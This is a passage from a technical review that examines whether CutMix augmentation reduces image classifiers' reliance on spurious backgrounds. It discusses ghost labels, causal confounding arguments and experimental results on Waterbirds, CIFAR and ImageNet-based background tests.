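| Receiving image (the patch covers its object) | 3.7% | 45.4% |

Multiplying the two columns and adding the results shows that about 3.7% of all label weight went to objects that did not appear in the mixed image. The rarer case contributes nearly half of this. A patch that hides a whole object is usually large but still leaves much of the receiving image's background in view, so almost half of the label is assigned for that background alone.

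The problem is worst for small objects. For the smallest fifth of objects, ghost labels occurred in 33% of the mixed images. Nauen and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the smallest tenth, ranging from about a third to nearly half. The average gap between label and visible object was about 28 points for images with small objects, and close to zero for objects that filled the frame. SAM3 found no object in 1.6% of the images, so missed objects can explain only a small part of these figures.

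Another measurement, based on where people look, gives a similar gap. *TdAttenMix* (Wang, Gu and Lu, 2025) used recordings of people's gaze as they told similar classes apart, and computed the share of that gaze that fell on the visible part of each source image. CutMix's labels differed from these shares by 26.2 points. Choosing patches by visual prominence reduced the gap to 18.9 points, which is still large. Gaze and object outlines measure different things but give errors of roughly the same size, so the error is unlikely to result from the use of outlines alone.

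The ImageNet frequencies do not carry over directly to a dataset with two classes. With 1,000 classes, two random images almost always have different labels, so a ghost label is nearly always for an absent class. In Waterbirds, only 36% of random pairs combine a landbird with a waterbird. In the other pairs, both images have the same label, so how CutMix divides it makes no difference. Ghost labels are therefore less frequent in Waterbirds, but when one is for the wrong bird, the mixed image usually contains the matching background.

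Background patches do little visible harm to ordinary accuracy. Qin and colleagues cut patches from different regions of CIFAR-100 images and pasted them at random positions. Accuracy was 84.07% with patches centred on regions that mattered to the network, 83.93% with patches centred on unimportant regions, and 81.20% without mixing. This fits the idea that background patches teach the network something useful for test images whose backgrounds resemble those in the training images. The evidence is weak, though, because a patch centred on the background can still include part of the object, and Qin and colleagues did not test on changed backgrounds.

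The usual remedy for ghost labels is to set the label from the visible object instead of the patch area. In the blue-patch example, the label would then be 1 for landbird, and the colour rule would give the wrong label.

### Soft labels and steady features

Soft labels may also favour backgrounds for a reason unrelated to missing objects. In *For Better or For Worse?*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) analysed linear classifiers, which add up an image's features with fixed weights, on a two-class problem. Each image has a *low-variance* feature, such as a fixed background, and a *high-variance* feature, such as an object that looks different from picture to picture. The object separates the classes by a wider margin than the background does.

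Standard training with a penalty on large weights puts at least half of the classifier's squared weight on the object, but with mixup, the weight on the object shrinks towards zero as the background within each class becomes more uniform. The same happens with label smoothing, which moves a little of every label to the other classes without changing the image.

With a soft label such as 0.75, the loss increases when the output is too high as well as when it is too low. With a one-hot label, a more confident correct answer always lowers the loss, so an object that sometimes gives very strong evidence does no harm. Under a soft label, variation in the object's appearance makes the output overshoot and undershoot. A uniform background gives the same output every time, so a classifier that uses it can match the soft label more exactly.

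Chidambaram and Ge proved the result for mixup and label smoothing but not for CutMix. CutMix also uses soft labels, so a similar effect is plausible, but its targets vary with the patch and its images keep their regions intact. The theorem also covers the case where the background becomes an almost perfect predictor of the class. With a 95% correlation, the bias-conflicting images would counteract the model's reliance on the background.

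### New surroundings for the object

CutMix does put objects next to backgrounds they rarely appear with, which is a fair objection to the argument so far. In the blue-and-green example, only 5% of the original pictures showed a bird on the "wrong" colour, but 45% of the mixed images combine a waterbird on blue with a landbird on green. If the waterbird is in the patch, the patch has green around its edges.

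When CutMix pastes a patch from a waterbird image with a blue background into a landbird image with a green one, the mixed label still follows the colour rule. If the patch covers a quarter of the frame, the image is 25% blue and its label is 25% waterbird. A background swap would show the waterbird entirely on green and label it 100% waterbird, which makes the colour rule completely wrong for that image. CutMix can produce a label that contradicts an evenly spread colour only if at least one source image was already bias-conflicting.

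A patch that contains only bird is an exception. It adds "waterbird" to the label without adding any blue, so it supports the bird rule just as a background-only patch supports the colour rule. Bird-only patches are much rarer, because a box has to be small and well placed to fit inside the bird. With the central bird that covers a quarter of the frame, 1.0% of boxes contain only bird and 7.3% contain only background.

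The new surroundings may still help a network recognise objects in unfamiliar scenes. *Enhance Image Classification via Inter-Class Image Mixup with Diffusion Model* (2024) reports on classifiers trained on the original CUB photographs and tested on Waterbirds, whose backgrounds were new to them. CutMix raised accuracy from 56.7% to 60.1% for waterbirds on land and from 59.5% to 62.5% for waterbirds on water. The gap between the two backgrounds narrowed by only 0.4 percentage points, so most of the gain looks like better recognition of waterbirds in general. The training photographs also lacked the artificial 95% correlation, so the comparison cannot show whether CutMix would overcome it.

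*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) added CutMix to two methods that learn from unlabelled images and found it ineffective on the Background Challenge, a set of tests that change or remove backgrounds. Ghost labels cannot explain this result, because the representations were learned without mixed class labels. The result suggests that placing pieces of different scenes side by side is not enough to make a network ignore the background.

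## The causal argument: changing the image versus changing its causes

The calculation in the previous section showed that CutMix preserves the correlation between background colour and label. Reddy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a causal argument. They argue that an augmentation can remove confounding only by changing one of the image's causes, such as the object's shape or colour, and that CutMix changes only the finished image.

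### The causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. In Reddy and colleagues' graph, confounders $U_1,\dots,U_m$ have arrows to the causal feature $Z_0$ and to the attributes $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$. The causal feature and the attributes all have arrows to the image $X$, but only $Z_0$ determines the true label $Y$. A classifier converts $X$ into an internal representation $\phi(X)$, from which it computes a prediction $\hat Y$.

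In the blue-and-green bird pictures, $U$ might be where the photographer worked. Photos taken on the coast show mostly waterbirds and blue backgrounds, while photos taken inland show mostly landbirds and green ones. The bird and the background occur together, but neither causes the other.

The bird is connected to the prediction in two ways. One is the causal path, in which the bird affects the picture and the picture affects the prediction:

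$$Z_0 \to X \to \phi(X) \to \hat Y .$$

The other is a *back-door path*, which leaves $Z_0$ through an arrow that points into it:

$$Z_0 \leftarrow U \to Z_i \to X \to \phi(X) \to \hat Y .$$

A waterbird makes it more likely that the photographer was on the coast, and therefore that the background is blue. If the classifier responded to the blue, its predictions would correlate with the bird even if it ignored the bird's body.

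The bird and the background also both cause the picture, which gives the path $Z_0 \to X \leftarrow Z_i$. The picture is a *collider* on this path because both arrows point into it. The path creates no correlation between the bird and the background unless someone selects pictures by their content.

### Observing a colour and setting it

The *do-operator*, from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, distinguishes setting a variable's value from observing it. In the graph, $do(Z_i = z)$ deletes every arrow into $Z_i$ and fixes $Z_i$ at $z$.

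In the example, 95% of the birds on blue are waterbirds, so $p(\text{waterbird} \mid \text{blue}) = 0.95$. If someone repainted the backgrounds of random pictures blue, the birds would stay the same and half would be waterbirds, so $p(\text{waterbird} \mid do(\text{blue})) = 0.5$. Without a confounder, the two probabilities would be equal.

Reddy and colleagues measure the gap with a quantity called directed information,

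$$I(Z_0 \to Z_i) = E\left[\log \frac{p(Z_0 \mid Z_i)}{p(Z_0 \mid do(Z_i))}\right],$$

and add up both directions to get their measure of confounding:

$$\mathrm{CNF}(Z_0;Z_i) = I(Z_0 \to Z_i) + I(Z_i \to Z_0).$$

In this graph, setting an attribute has no effect on the causal feature, so $p(Z_0 \mid do(Z_i)) = p(Z_0)$. The same holds in the other direction. After this substitution, each term equals the *mutual information*

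$$I(Z_0;Z_i) = E\left[\log \frac{p(Z_0,Z_i)}{p(Z_0)\,p(Z_i)}\right],$$

which measures how much one variable reveals about the other and is zero only when they are independent. The measure of confounding is therefore $2 \times I(Z_0;Z_i)$. For the bird pictures, with natural logarithms, the mutual information is $0.95 \ln 1.9 + 0.05 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.495$, and the confounding is 0.99.

Reddy and colleagues also computed the measure for coloured handwritten digits. It was 0.07 when digit and colour took a preset combination 10% of the time, 0.25 at 20%, 1.24 at 50% and 4.04 at 95%. They describe confounding as directly proportional to the correlation, but the measure rises faster than that, more than tripling when the percentage doubles from 10% to 20%.

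Adding the directed information in the two directions works here because neither variable causes the other. If one did, it would be positive in one direction even without a confounder. *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Reddy and Balasubramanian, 2024) therefore bases a later measure on the smaller of the two values.

### Four kinds of intervention

Reddy and colleagues sort augmentations by the variable each one changes. The table gives an example of each kind for a training set in which most 7s are red.

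| Intervention | Example | Confounding in the new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| On the causal feature, $do(Z_0)$ | Turn a red 7 into a red 3 and label it 3 | 0 |
| On the attributes, $do(Z_i)$ | Turn a red 7 into a green 7 | 0 |
| On both | Draw digit and colour independently | 0 |
| On the image, $do(X)$ | Cut, blend or distort the finished picture | Not removed |

An intervention on the causal feature $Z_0$ deletes the arrow from $U$ to $Z_0$. An intervention on the attribute $Z_i$, such as a background swap, deletes the arrow from $U$ to $Z_i$. Either one breaks the path $Z_0 \leftarrow U \to Z_i$. The only remaining path between $Z_0$ and $Z_i$ runs through the collider $X$, so they are independent and their mutual information is zero.

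Reddy and colleagues prefer to intervene on $Z_0$, the digit itself. Changing the attributes removes all the confounding only if it covers every confounded attribute, and there may be no full list of them. Randomizing the digit makes it independent of all of them.

The measure is zero only for the new pictures. Training normally combines these with the originals, which remain confounded. If half the bird pictures kept their original combinations and the other half had random ones, bird and background would agree in 72.5% of the pictures, and the measure would fall from 0.99 to 0.21.

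Reddy and colleagues place CutMix, mixup, Cutout and AugMix in the $do(X)$ class. In their account, the causes first produce an ordinary picture $X' = g(Z_0,\dots,Z_n)$, and the augmentation then sets $X = h(X')$, where $h$ is the cutting or blending. The confounders have already acted by then, so every piece of the picture keeps its original combination of shape and colour. They also claim that intervening on $X$ deletes the arrow from $Z_0$ to $X$ and so makes the causal feature harder to learn.

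### Results on digits and faces

To test these ideas, Reddy and colleagues made three confounded versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the first, each digit had a preset colour 95% of the time. The second, already described, gave the background a preset colour too. The third used textures in place of colours. In all three training sets, the digits 0 to 4 were thin and 5 to 9 were thick. The test images had none of these correlations.

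They trained a small network on each dataset with several augmentations. The generative models were a conditional GAN, a conditional VAE and a conditional diffusion model, which can each produce an image of a requested digit. CycleGAN translates images from one set into the style of another, and CGN generates shape, texture and background separately. The last column gives accuracy at recognising blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

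| Method (results from Reddy and colleagues) | Intervenes on | Coloured digits | Coloured digits and backgrounds | Textured digits and backgrounds | CelebA hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% | 91.2% |
| Standard, unconfounded images repeated | – | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% | 92.6% |
| CutMix | $X$ | 43.7% | 32.0% | 16.6% | 91.1% |
| AugMix | $X$ | 73.0% | 54.1% | 36.6% | 91.1% |
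| CycleGAN | $Z_i$ | 68.8% | 46.3% | 34.7% | 90.5% |
| CGN | $Z_0$ and $Z_i$ | 42.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 72.9% |
| Conditional GAN | $Z_0$ | 61.3% | 41.0% | 17.5% | 90.8% |
| Conditional VAE | $Z_0$ | 69.3% | 51.6% | 31.9% | 91.3% |
| Conditional diffusion | $Z_0$ | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% | 94.7% |

CutMix lowered accuracy on the digits by 18 to 26 points, and its accuracy on the textured digits was not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The diffusion model gave the best result in every column.

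*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Dash and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, also found that CutMix scored lower than standard training on the digits, with 20.4%, 23.1% and 12.1% against 46.4%, 43.3% and 28.3%. The two papers describe the datasets identically, yet standard training scored 23 points higher on the coloured digits in the later one. CGN's scores on the digits, however, are the same in both papers to the second decimal place. The later table therefore seems to combine old and new runs, and its comparison of CGN with standard training is unreliable. The CutMix scores did change, so this problem does not affect them.

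CutMix and standard training performed about equally well on CelebA hair colour, where the confounding was much weaker. Reddy and colleagues chose the training photographs so that a quarter of the men and two thirds of the women were blond. Guessing hair colour from gender would be right for 73% of these photographs, compared with 64% for always answering "not blond". Using gender as a shortcut therefore adds little accuracy, and hair colour is easy to see.

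A second, harder CelebA experiment tested smile recognition. The training set had 37,000 unsmiling and 3,000 smiling men, and 10,000 unsmiling and 40,000 smiling women. Predicting "smiling" for every woman and "not smiling" for every man would be right for 86% of these photographs. The test set reversed the correlation, so the same rule would score only 11%. Standard training reached 80.9% accuracy, CutMix 79.3% and the diffusion model 87.4%. CutMix scored 1.6 points below standard training, with reported spreads of 1.0 and 0.7 points. This is only weak evidence that CutMix did harm, and no evidence that it reduced the confounding.

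### Mixed images still depend on the object

The claim that CutMix deletes the arrow from $Z_0$ to $X$ does not hold. Deleting it would require choosing the new image without regard to the original, for example by replacing it with random noise. CutMix computes the new image from the originals, so a different bird in the original gives a different mixed image. The path is longer, but still there:

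$$Z_0 \to X' \to X .$$

Reddy and Balasubramanian call an intervention *hard* if it removes the influence of a variable's causes, and *soft* if it changes how the variable depends on them without removing their influence. CutMix is a soft intervention on the image.

Results on other datasets also contradict the claim. Yun and colleagues applied CutMix to every training batch on ImageNet and still improved accuracy, which would be impossible if mixed images contained no information about their objects. On CelebA, CutMix scored about the same as standard training, even though the supposed deletion would have affected faces as much as digits.

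The claim also cannot explain why a network would learn colour in preference to shape. A true intervention on $X$ would delete the arrows from the attributes as well as the arrow from $Z_0$. The mixed images would then contain no information about colour either, so a network could not learn the colour shortcut from them.

The argument also leaves out the mixed label. Cutout keeps the original label and CutMix mixes two labels in proportion to area, but the graph represents both methods the same way. The measure $\mathrm{CNF}(Z_0;Z_i)$ also can't be applied directly to a CutMix image, which may have two shapes and two colours. The correlation calculation in the previous section avoids this problem by comparing the mixed label with the share of the image that each colour fills.

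### Edits to a finished picture can remove confounding

An augmentation can weaken confounding even though it acts on the finished picture. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) starts from a similar graph, in which a hidden confounder affects both the label and the *domain*, the conditions under which the picture was collected. The domain determines features $h_d$, such as colour, and the label determines features $h_y$, such as shape. A function $f_X$ combines both sets of features into the picture.

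Ilse and colleagues then state when an edit has the same effect as an intervention:

$$\mathrm{aug}\big(f_X(h_d,h_y)\big) = f_X\big(do(h_d),\,h_y\big).$$

The left side edits a picture after it is made, while the right side changes the domain features and then makes the picture. If both give the same result, the edit simulates the intervention. Randomly changing the hue of a coloured digit meets this condition because it gives the picture that would have resulted from drawing the digit in another colour, with the same shape and label.

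They tested the idea on another coloured version of MNIST, with one label for the digits 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. They flipped 25% of the labels, so a classifier that used shape perfectly could score only 75%. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, which made it a better predictor than shape, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. A network trained the standard way scored 87.4% on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain, so it had relied mostly on colour. Randomly changing hue and position raised the test score to 74.1%, close to the 75% limit.

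Ilse and colleagues chose those edits by training a network to recognise the domain from pictures altered by one augmentation at a time. They selected the augmentations that made the domain hardest to recognise, since these remove the most information about it. This method requires pictures from several labelled domains, but not a label for each attribute.

When Ilse and colleagues applied every augmentation on their list at once, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 65.4% on the coloured digits and from 95.9% to 70.5% on digits whose domains differed in rotation. They attribute the losses to combinations of augmentations that destroy the causal features.

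One experiment used artificial data, so the damage could be controlled exactly. Each example had five numbers that depended on the domain and five that depended on the label. Adding random noise to all five domain numbers worked as well as removing them. Adding noise to the label numbers increased the error, but the result was still better than with no augmentation as long as at least three domain numbers also received noise. An imperfect edit can therefore help if it disrupts the attribute more than the causal feature.

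*An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a linear model. With unlimited data, augmentations that leave the correct output unchanged never increase confounding bias, and they reduce it only if they disturb the features responsible for the spurious correlation. If colour is spuriously correlated with the output, for instance, adding random noise to colour makes it a less reliable predictor, so the model relies on it less.

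Neither result applies to CutMix. Akbar and colleagues assume that the correct output stays the same, but CutMix changes the label along with the image. CutMix also fails the condition of Ilse and colleagues. Changing only the colour of a red 7 could not produce an image that is three quarters red 7 and one quarter green 3, because mixing also changes the shape.

### AugMix and CutMix differ in what they preserve

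Reddy and colleagues say CutMix and AugMix both did worse than the methods based on standard training, and attribute this to the intervention on $X$. Their results only partly support this. AugMix beat plain standard training by 3.3 points on the coloured digits and by 4.1 points when the backgrounds were coloured too. It scored 5.2 points lower on the textured digits, and in all three cases it did worse than repeating the unconfounded images.

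The two methods have little in common beyond acting on finished pictures. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) makes several altered copies of a single image, using operations such as rotation, shifting and reducing the number of colour levels. It blends the copies with one another and then with the original. The label stays the same, and an extra term in the loss penalises the network for giving different predictions on different versions of the image. The method adds no second object, and the original object usually remains visible.

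CutMix and AugMix also affect robustness differently. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, after adding noise, blur and other corruptions to the test images. The average error was 29.0% with standard training, 30.3% with CutMix and 12.5% with AugMix. This is another reason not to expect the same result from both methods just because both edit finished images, although the experiment did not test confounding.

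### Other explanations for CutMix's low scores

If CutMix only preserved the correlation between colour and label, it should have done about as well as standard training, which uses data with the same correlation. Something else must have caused the fall of 18 to 26 points.

Damage to the digits is an obvious candidate. A bird or a face usually remains recognisable when a rectangle covers part of it, but a digit has only a few strokes, and losing one can make it look like another digit, as when an 8 loses its left edge and resembles a 3. Half the training digits were also artificially thin. Any remaining piece of a red stroke is still red, so cutting up digits could push a network towards colour even if the correlation stayed the same.

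An experiment on the same digits without confounding would help separate these effects. If CutMix still lost 20 points, damage to the shapes would explain most of the fall, and if it lost none, the confounding must play a part. Reddy and colleagues do not report this comparison. The faces are a rough substitute because their parts are easier to recognise. CutMix scored about the same as standard training on the faces, despite a strong correlation between smiling and gender, which suggests that the digits' fragility contributed to the fall.

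The results may also depend on the version of CutMix. Reddy and colleagues describe assembling images from randomly extracted patches of other images, whereas the original method pastes one rectangle from one other image. But they also say they used the official code for every baseline, so it is unclear which version produced the scores.

The label rule matters especially when a picture has several patches. Suppose a picture combines equal patches from four random bird pictures. If its label averages the four source labels by patch area, the label's correlation with background colour is still 0.90. If the label comes from only one of the four pictures, that correlation falls to 0.45, but the correlation with the visible birds also falls, from 1.00 to 0.50. Training on such labels would be much harder, with or without confounding.

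### What the generators were given

The comparison with the diffusion model is uneven because training the generators required attribute labels, which CutMix did not use. Reddy and colleagues trained all the conditional generative models on the unconfounded part of the training set, about 5% of the digits. Finding these images requires labels for the attributes as well as the digits. CutMix paired images at random.

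*A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) points out that when a confounder is hidden, the same images can support different predictions about an intervention. If every 7 in a collection is red, we can't tell from the images alone whether a 7 would look different in green or whether redness is part of being a 7. To find out, we need counterexamples or outside knowledge.

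A fairer baseline is standard training with the unconfounded images repeated until there are as many of them as there are images in the original dataset. This uses the same information without a generator. It beat standard training on all three digit datasets, but the diffusion model beat it by a further 5, 16 and 17 points. The generated images therefore helped more than just knowing which examples were unconfounded.

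They added nothing on the smiling task, where training on the unconfounded photographs alone scored 88.5%, slightly above the diffusion model's 87.4%. Reddy and colleagues had at least 3,000 photographs of each combination of gender and expression, which seems to have been enough for the network to learn to recognize a smile.

Intervening on the right variable did not guarantee success either. The conditional GAN changed $Z_0$, as the diffusion model did, but scored below standard training on all three digit datasets. The intervention in the graph is perfect by definition, but a real generator can draw the wrong digit or bring back the correlation it was meant to remove. The "unconfounded" digits were also imperfect examples, because every 0 to 4 in the training set was thin, so a generator had no thick 3 to learn from.

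### Which part of the argument holds

The result about independence holds despite these objections. New images have no confounding between shape and colour if one is sampled independently of the other and the label follows the shape. CutMix does not sample either one independently, and its labels do not follow the shape.

Some edits to an image have the same effect as changing one of its causes, so editing an image and changing its causes are not separate categories. A more useful test is whether an edit randomises the attribute while leaving the label unchanged. Random hue changes and random background swaps do both, while mirroring and CutMix leave the background correlated with the label.

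This test requires knowing which property is the attribute and which is the causal feature. Random hue removes a shortcut when the task is to recognise digits, but it removes the causal feature when the task is to recognise blond hair.

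## What CutMix does to reliance on backgrounds in experiments

Experiments on photographs do not show that CutMix reliably makes a network less dependent on backgrounds. On natural photographs, where the background only weakly predicts the label, CutMix changed this dependence little and sometimes slightly increased it. On composed images with a strong correlation between background and label, an augmentation package that included CutMix did serious damage, but CutMix was only one of its three parts. The original robustness tests by Yun and colleagues did not change the link between class and background, so the evidence comes from later work.

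### Accuracy across background colours

A network that ignores backgrounds should recognise birds about equally well against green, blue and brown. To test this, *Better May Not Be Fairer* (Chiu, Chen and Ma, 2022) labelled the background colour of all 20,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, creating CIFAR10-B and CIFAR100-B. The labels are seven colours and an "others" category for images without one clear colour. Two people checked 500 of the labels, with an agreement rate of 91.8%.

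Chiu and colleagues measured the unevenness across colours with a quantity they call MacroStd. For a class $c$ whose test images fall into colour groups of size $n_i$ with accuracies $s_i$, they compute

$$\sigma_c^2 = \frac{\sum_i n_i\,(s_i-\bar s)^2}{\sum_i n_i - 1},$$

where $\bar s$ is the accuracy on the whole class. MacroStd is the square root of the average of $\sigma_c^2$ over all classes. A lower value means that accuracy varies less with background colour.

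The experiments used ResNet-18, a small standard network, trained with several augmentations. AutoAugment, in the last row, applies combinations of simple edits that a search algorithm selected.

| Training (results from Chiu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 MacroStd | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 MacroStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.16% | 2.24 | 78.52% | 12.24 |
| Cutout | 95.94% | 1.91 | 78.21% | 12.45 |
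| mixup | 95.96% | 2.17 | 77.91% | 11.94 |
| CutMix | 96.17% | 1.91 | 78.87% | 12.62 |
| AutoAugment | 95.82% | 2.11 | 78.57% | 11.74 |

CutMix reduced the spread on CIFAR-10 and increased it on CIFAR-100. Both changes are hard to interpret, because small groups give noisy accuracies and MacroStd counts that noise as unevenness. Suppose colour had no effect, so that a network had the same chance $p$ of classifying any image of a class correctly. For a class with $n$ test images in $G$ colour groups, the expected value of $\sigma_c^2$ would still be

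$$\frac{(G-1)\,p(1-p)}{n-1}.$$

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, divided into seven or eight colour groups. Noise alone would give a MacroStd of about 1.8 at the accuracy of standard training and about 1.6 at CutMix's higher accuracy, because error rates vary less between groups when there are fewer errors. About half of the fall in the squared MacroStd therefore comes from higher accuracy, and the rest is small enough to be due to chance. Chiu and colleagues report no error bars.

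CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and some colour groups contain a single image. Only one image shows a bear on a white background, for example, so accuracy for that group must be 0% or 100%. Noise alone would give a MacroStd of about 10 on this dataset, which is most of the measured 12, so the rise of 0.38 with CutMix means little.

Chiu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 between accuracy and MacroStd across training methods on CIFAR-10, which they count in favour of the measure. The correlation also fits the calculation above, in which MacroStd falls whenever a network makes fewer mistakes, whatever caused them.

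Uneven accuracy is also only indirect evidence of a shortcut. A white cat on a white background may be hard to see, so even a network that used only the cat's body might do worse on it.

Chiu and colleagues got better results by combining CutMix with FlowAug, their own augmentation, which uses a generative model to change an image's overall style, including its colours. On CIFAR-100, the combination lowered MacroStd to 11.20, from 12.17 with FlowAug alone, and raised accuracy to 81.57%. CutMix evidently does not stop another method from making accuracy more even across colours, though part of this improvement again comes from the model making fewer errors.

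### Exchanging the backgrounds

The Backgrounds Challenge tests reliance on backgrounds more directly by editing the test images. It uses photographs from 370 ImageNet classes, grouped into nine categories such as dogs and birds. Some of its test sets remove the object or the background, and others paste the object onto a background from another photograph.

The *background gap* is a network's accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own category (Mixed-Same) minus its accuracy when the backgrounds come from random categories (Mixed-Rand). Cutting and pasting may itself make an object harder to recognise, but it affects both sets, so the subtraction largely cancels this effect. The gap therefore mainly measures how much accuracy the network loses when the background no longer matches the object.

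*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* applied this test to MoCo v2 and BYOL, two methods that learn from unlabelled images. MoCo v2 makes two randomly altered views of each photograph, for instance by cropping it in two places, and trains the network to pick out the second view from among views of other photographs. BYOL predicts the network's representation of one view from the other, without using other photographs for comparison.

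Both methods can learn to rely on backgrounds without any class labels. One crop of a zebra photograph may show the zebra while another shows only savannah, and training then pushes the network to represent the two crops alike.

The experiment followed an earlier procedure called i-Mix, which divides the training target between source photographs instead of classes. A mixed view that takes a share $\lambda$ from photograph A and the rest from photograph B is trained to match the second view of A with weight $\lambda$ and the second view of B with weight $1-\lambda$. For MoCo v2, this gives the ordinary CutMix loss, with the probabilities of the two matches replacing the class probabilities. BYOL has no such probabilities, so the procedure divides its prediction target between A and B in the same proportion.

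The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the learned representation, using the original images and the nine category labels. The table gives its accuracy on each test set.

| Test images | MoCo v2 | with mixup | with CutMix | BYOL | with mixup | with CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 89.2% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 85.7% | 86.5% |
| Background only, black box over the object | 31.3% | 28.5% | 32.5% | 25.6% | 26.0% | 28.5% |
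| Background only, box filled with more background | 44.9% | 44.4% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 41.0% | 45.9% |
| Object only, on black | 63.6% | 69.5% | 63.8% | 61.0% | 61.8% | 61.3% |
| Object on a background from its own category | 81.0% | 80.9% | 81.5% | 79.3% | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Object on a background from a random category | 60.3% | 60.7% | 59.1% | 58.0% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Object on a background from the next category | 55.5% | 57.3% | 53.8% | 53.4% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
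| **Background gap (points)** | **20.6** | **20.2** | **22.4** | **21.3** | **22.3** | **23.3** |

CutMix widened the gap by 1.8 points for MoCo v2 and by 2.0 for BYOL. Mixup narrowed it by 0.5 points for MoCo v2 and widened it by 1.1 for BYOL. The baseline gaps varied by 0.4 and 0.6 points over three training runs, so the increases with CutMix are probably real, though small.

The increase seems to come from networks learning more about backgrounds without learning less about objects. In the other rows, accuracy with CutMix on isolated objects stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline, while accuracy on images whose objects were replaced with more background rose by about 3 points in both methods. CutMix was meant to make networks use more of the image, and in this case the extra part was background.

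The divided target may contribute to this. If a patch contains only savannah from photograph B, the loss still trains the network to treat the mixed view as a partial match for B. The fault resembles a ghost label, although no class label is involved. The same paper makes a related point in explaining its own method, *background mixup*, which puts an object on another photograph's background and treats the result as a match only for the photograph that supplied the object. Background mixup narrowed the gap to 17.2 points for MoCo v2 and 17.5 for BYOL.

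CutMix did not improve ordinary accuracy in this experiment. It also had little effect on performance on sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted images, where mixup helped. CutMix may have been a poor fit for these training methods, so the result is weaker evidence about supervised training, where CutMix usually raises accuracy.

### Sky as evidence for an aeroplane

Another way to detect a shortcut is to look at which pixels affect a network's prediction. Kwon, Lee and colleagues did this in *Learning to Detour* for classifiers meant to help with segmentation, the task of marking every pixel that belongs to an object. The classifiers learned only from class labels, and their class activation maps then served as a first guess at the object's outline. If a network responds to the background as well as the object, its map extends past the object's edges.

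Kwon and colleagues' leading example is a photograph of an aeroplane with a vapour trail. The map of a classifier trained with CutMix includes part of the sky, especially around the trail. They conclude that the network used sky as a shortcut for aeroplanes, and they attribute this to CutMix placing patches over objects and backgrounds alike, which does not help the network tell them apart.

They also measured the effect over many photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection with 20 kinds of object. They chose common pairs of object and background: aeroplanes with sky, sheep with grass, cows with grass, boats with water and trains with tracks. To assign each pixel a share of the prediction, they used *integrated gradients*. This method starts from a black image, turns it gradually into the photograph, and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the class score along the way. With $I(x_i)$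 for the contribution of pixel $i$, they compared

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{object}} I(x_i)}{\sum_{i\in\text{background}} I(x_i)}$$

across augmentations. (They call this the "shortcut usage ratio", although a higher value means *less* use of the shortcut.) They also computed the background's share of all contributions.

By both measures, and for all five pairs, networks trained with CutMix or mixup relied more on the background than networks trained with the paper's own method, which recombines object and background features inside the network. Because the comparison covers only augmented networks, it does not show whether CutMix increased or reduced reliance on backgrounds relative to training without augmentation.

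Their comparison of localisation maps does include that baseline. They score each map by dividing the area it shares with the true outline by the total area the two cover, then average the scores over classes.

| Training (results from Kwon and colleagues) | Overlap with true outlines |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 48.3% |
| Cutout | 48.9% |
| mixup | 49.0% |
| CutMix | 49.2% |
| Context decoupling (pastes objects into other images) | 50.8% |
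| Kwon and colleagues' method | 52.4% |

CutMix thus gave slightly better maps than no augmentation, despite the aeroplane example. A map can gain overlap by covering more of the aeroplane's body, as CutMix was designed to achieve, and still include some sky. Because the difference is only 0.9 points, the safest reading is that CutMix did not make the maps worse overall.

### Composed images with a strong correlation

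In the photographs discussed so far, the links between class and background were not designed but came from how the images happened to be collected. Roder and Schweighofer used datasets whose designers had built in stronger links. They tested whether strong general-purpose augmentation is enough to overcome a spurious correlation by adding mixup, CutMix and random colour changes together to standard training, which already used random crops and mirroring.

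Their first dataset was Waterbirds. They trained on it once in full and once without the 240 bias-conflicting images, and tested on all four groups both times. The table compares the package with the other methods they tried, and with three large pretrained models that received no training on the task. Apart from Group DRO and DFR, which the first section introduced, the methods work as follows:

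- **AFR** retrains the last layer with more weight on images that the first network got wrong.
- **CORAL** makes a network's internal features statistically similar across backgrounds.
- **Chang and colleagues' method** uses object outlines to create extra images, some with the background replaced and some with the object removed.
- **AutoBackSwap**, Roder and Schweighofer's own method, swaps backgrounds automatically.

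| Method (Waterbirds, ResNet-50) | Worst group, all images | Average, all images | Worst group, no bias-conflicting images | Average, no bias-conflicting images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Standard + mixup, CutMix, colour changes | 74.3% | 87.4% | 15.9% | 61.5% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 88.5% | 22.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
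| CORAL | 78.4% | 93.6% | 22.0% | 65.0% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |
| SAM3, no training | 38.0% | 64.1% | 38.0% | 64.1% |
| CLIP, no training | 31.5% | 60.0% | 31.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, no training | 70.6% | 86.5% | 70.6% | 86.5% |

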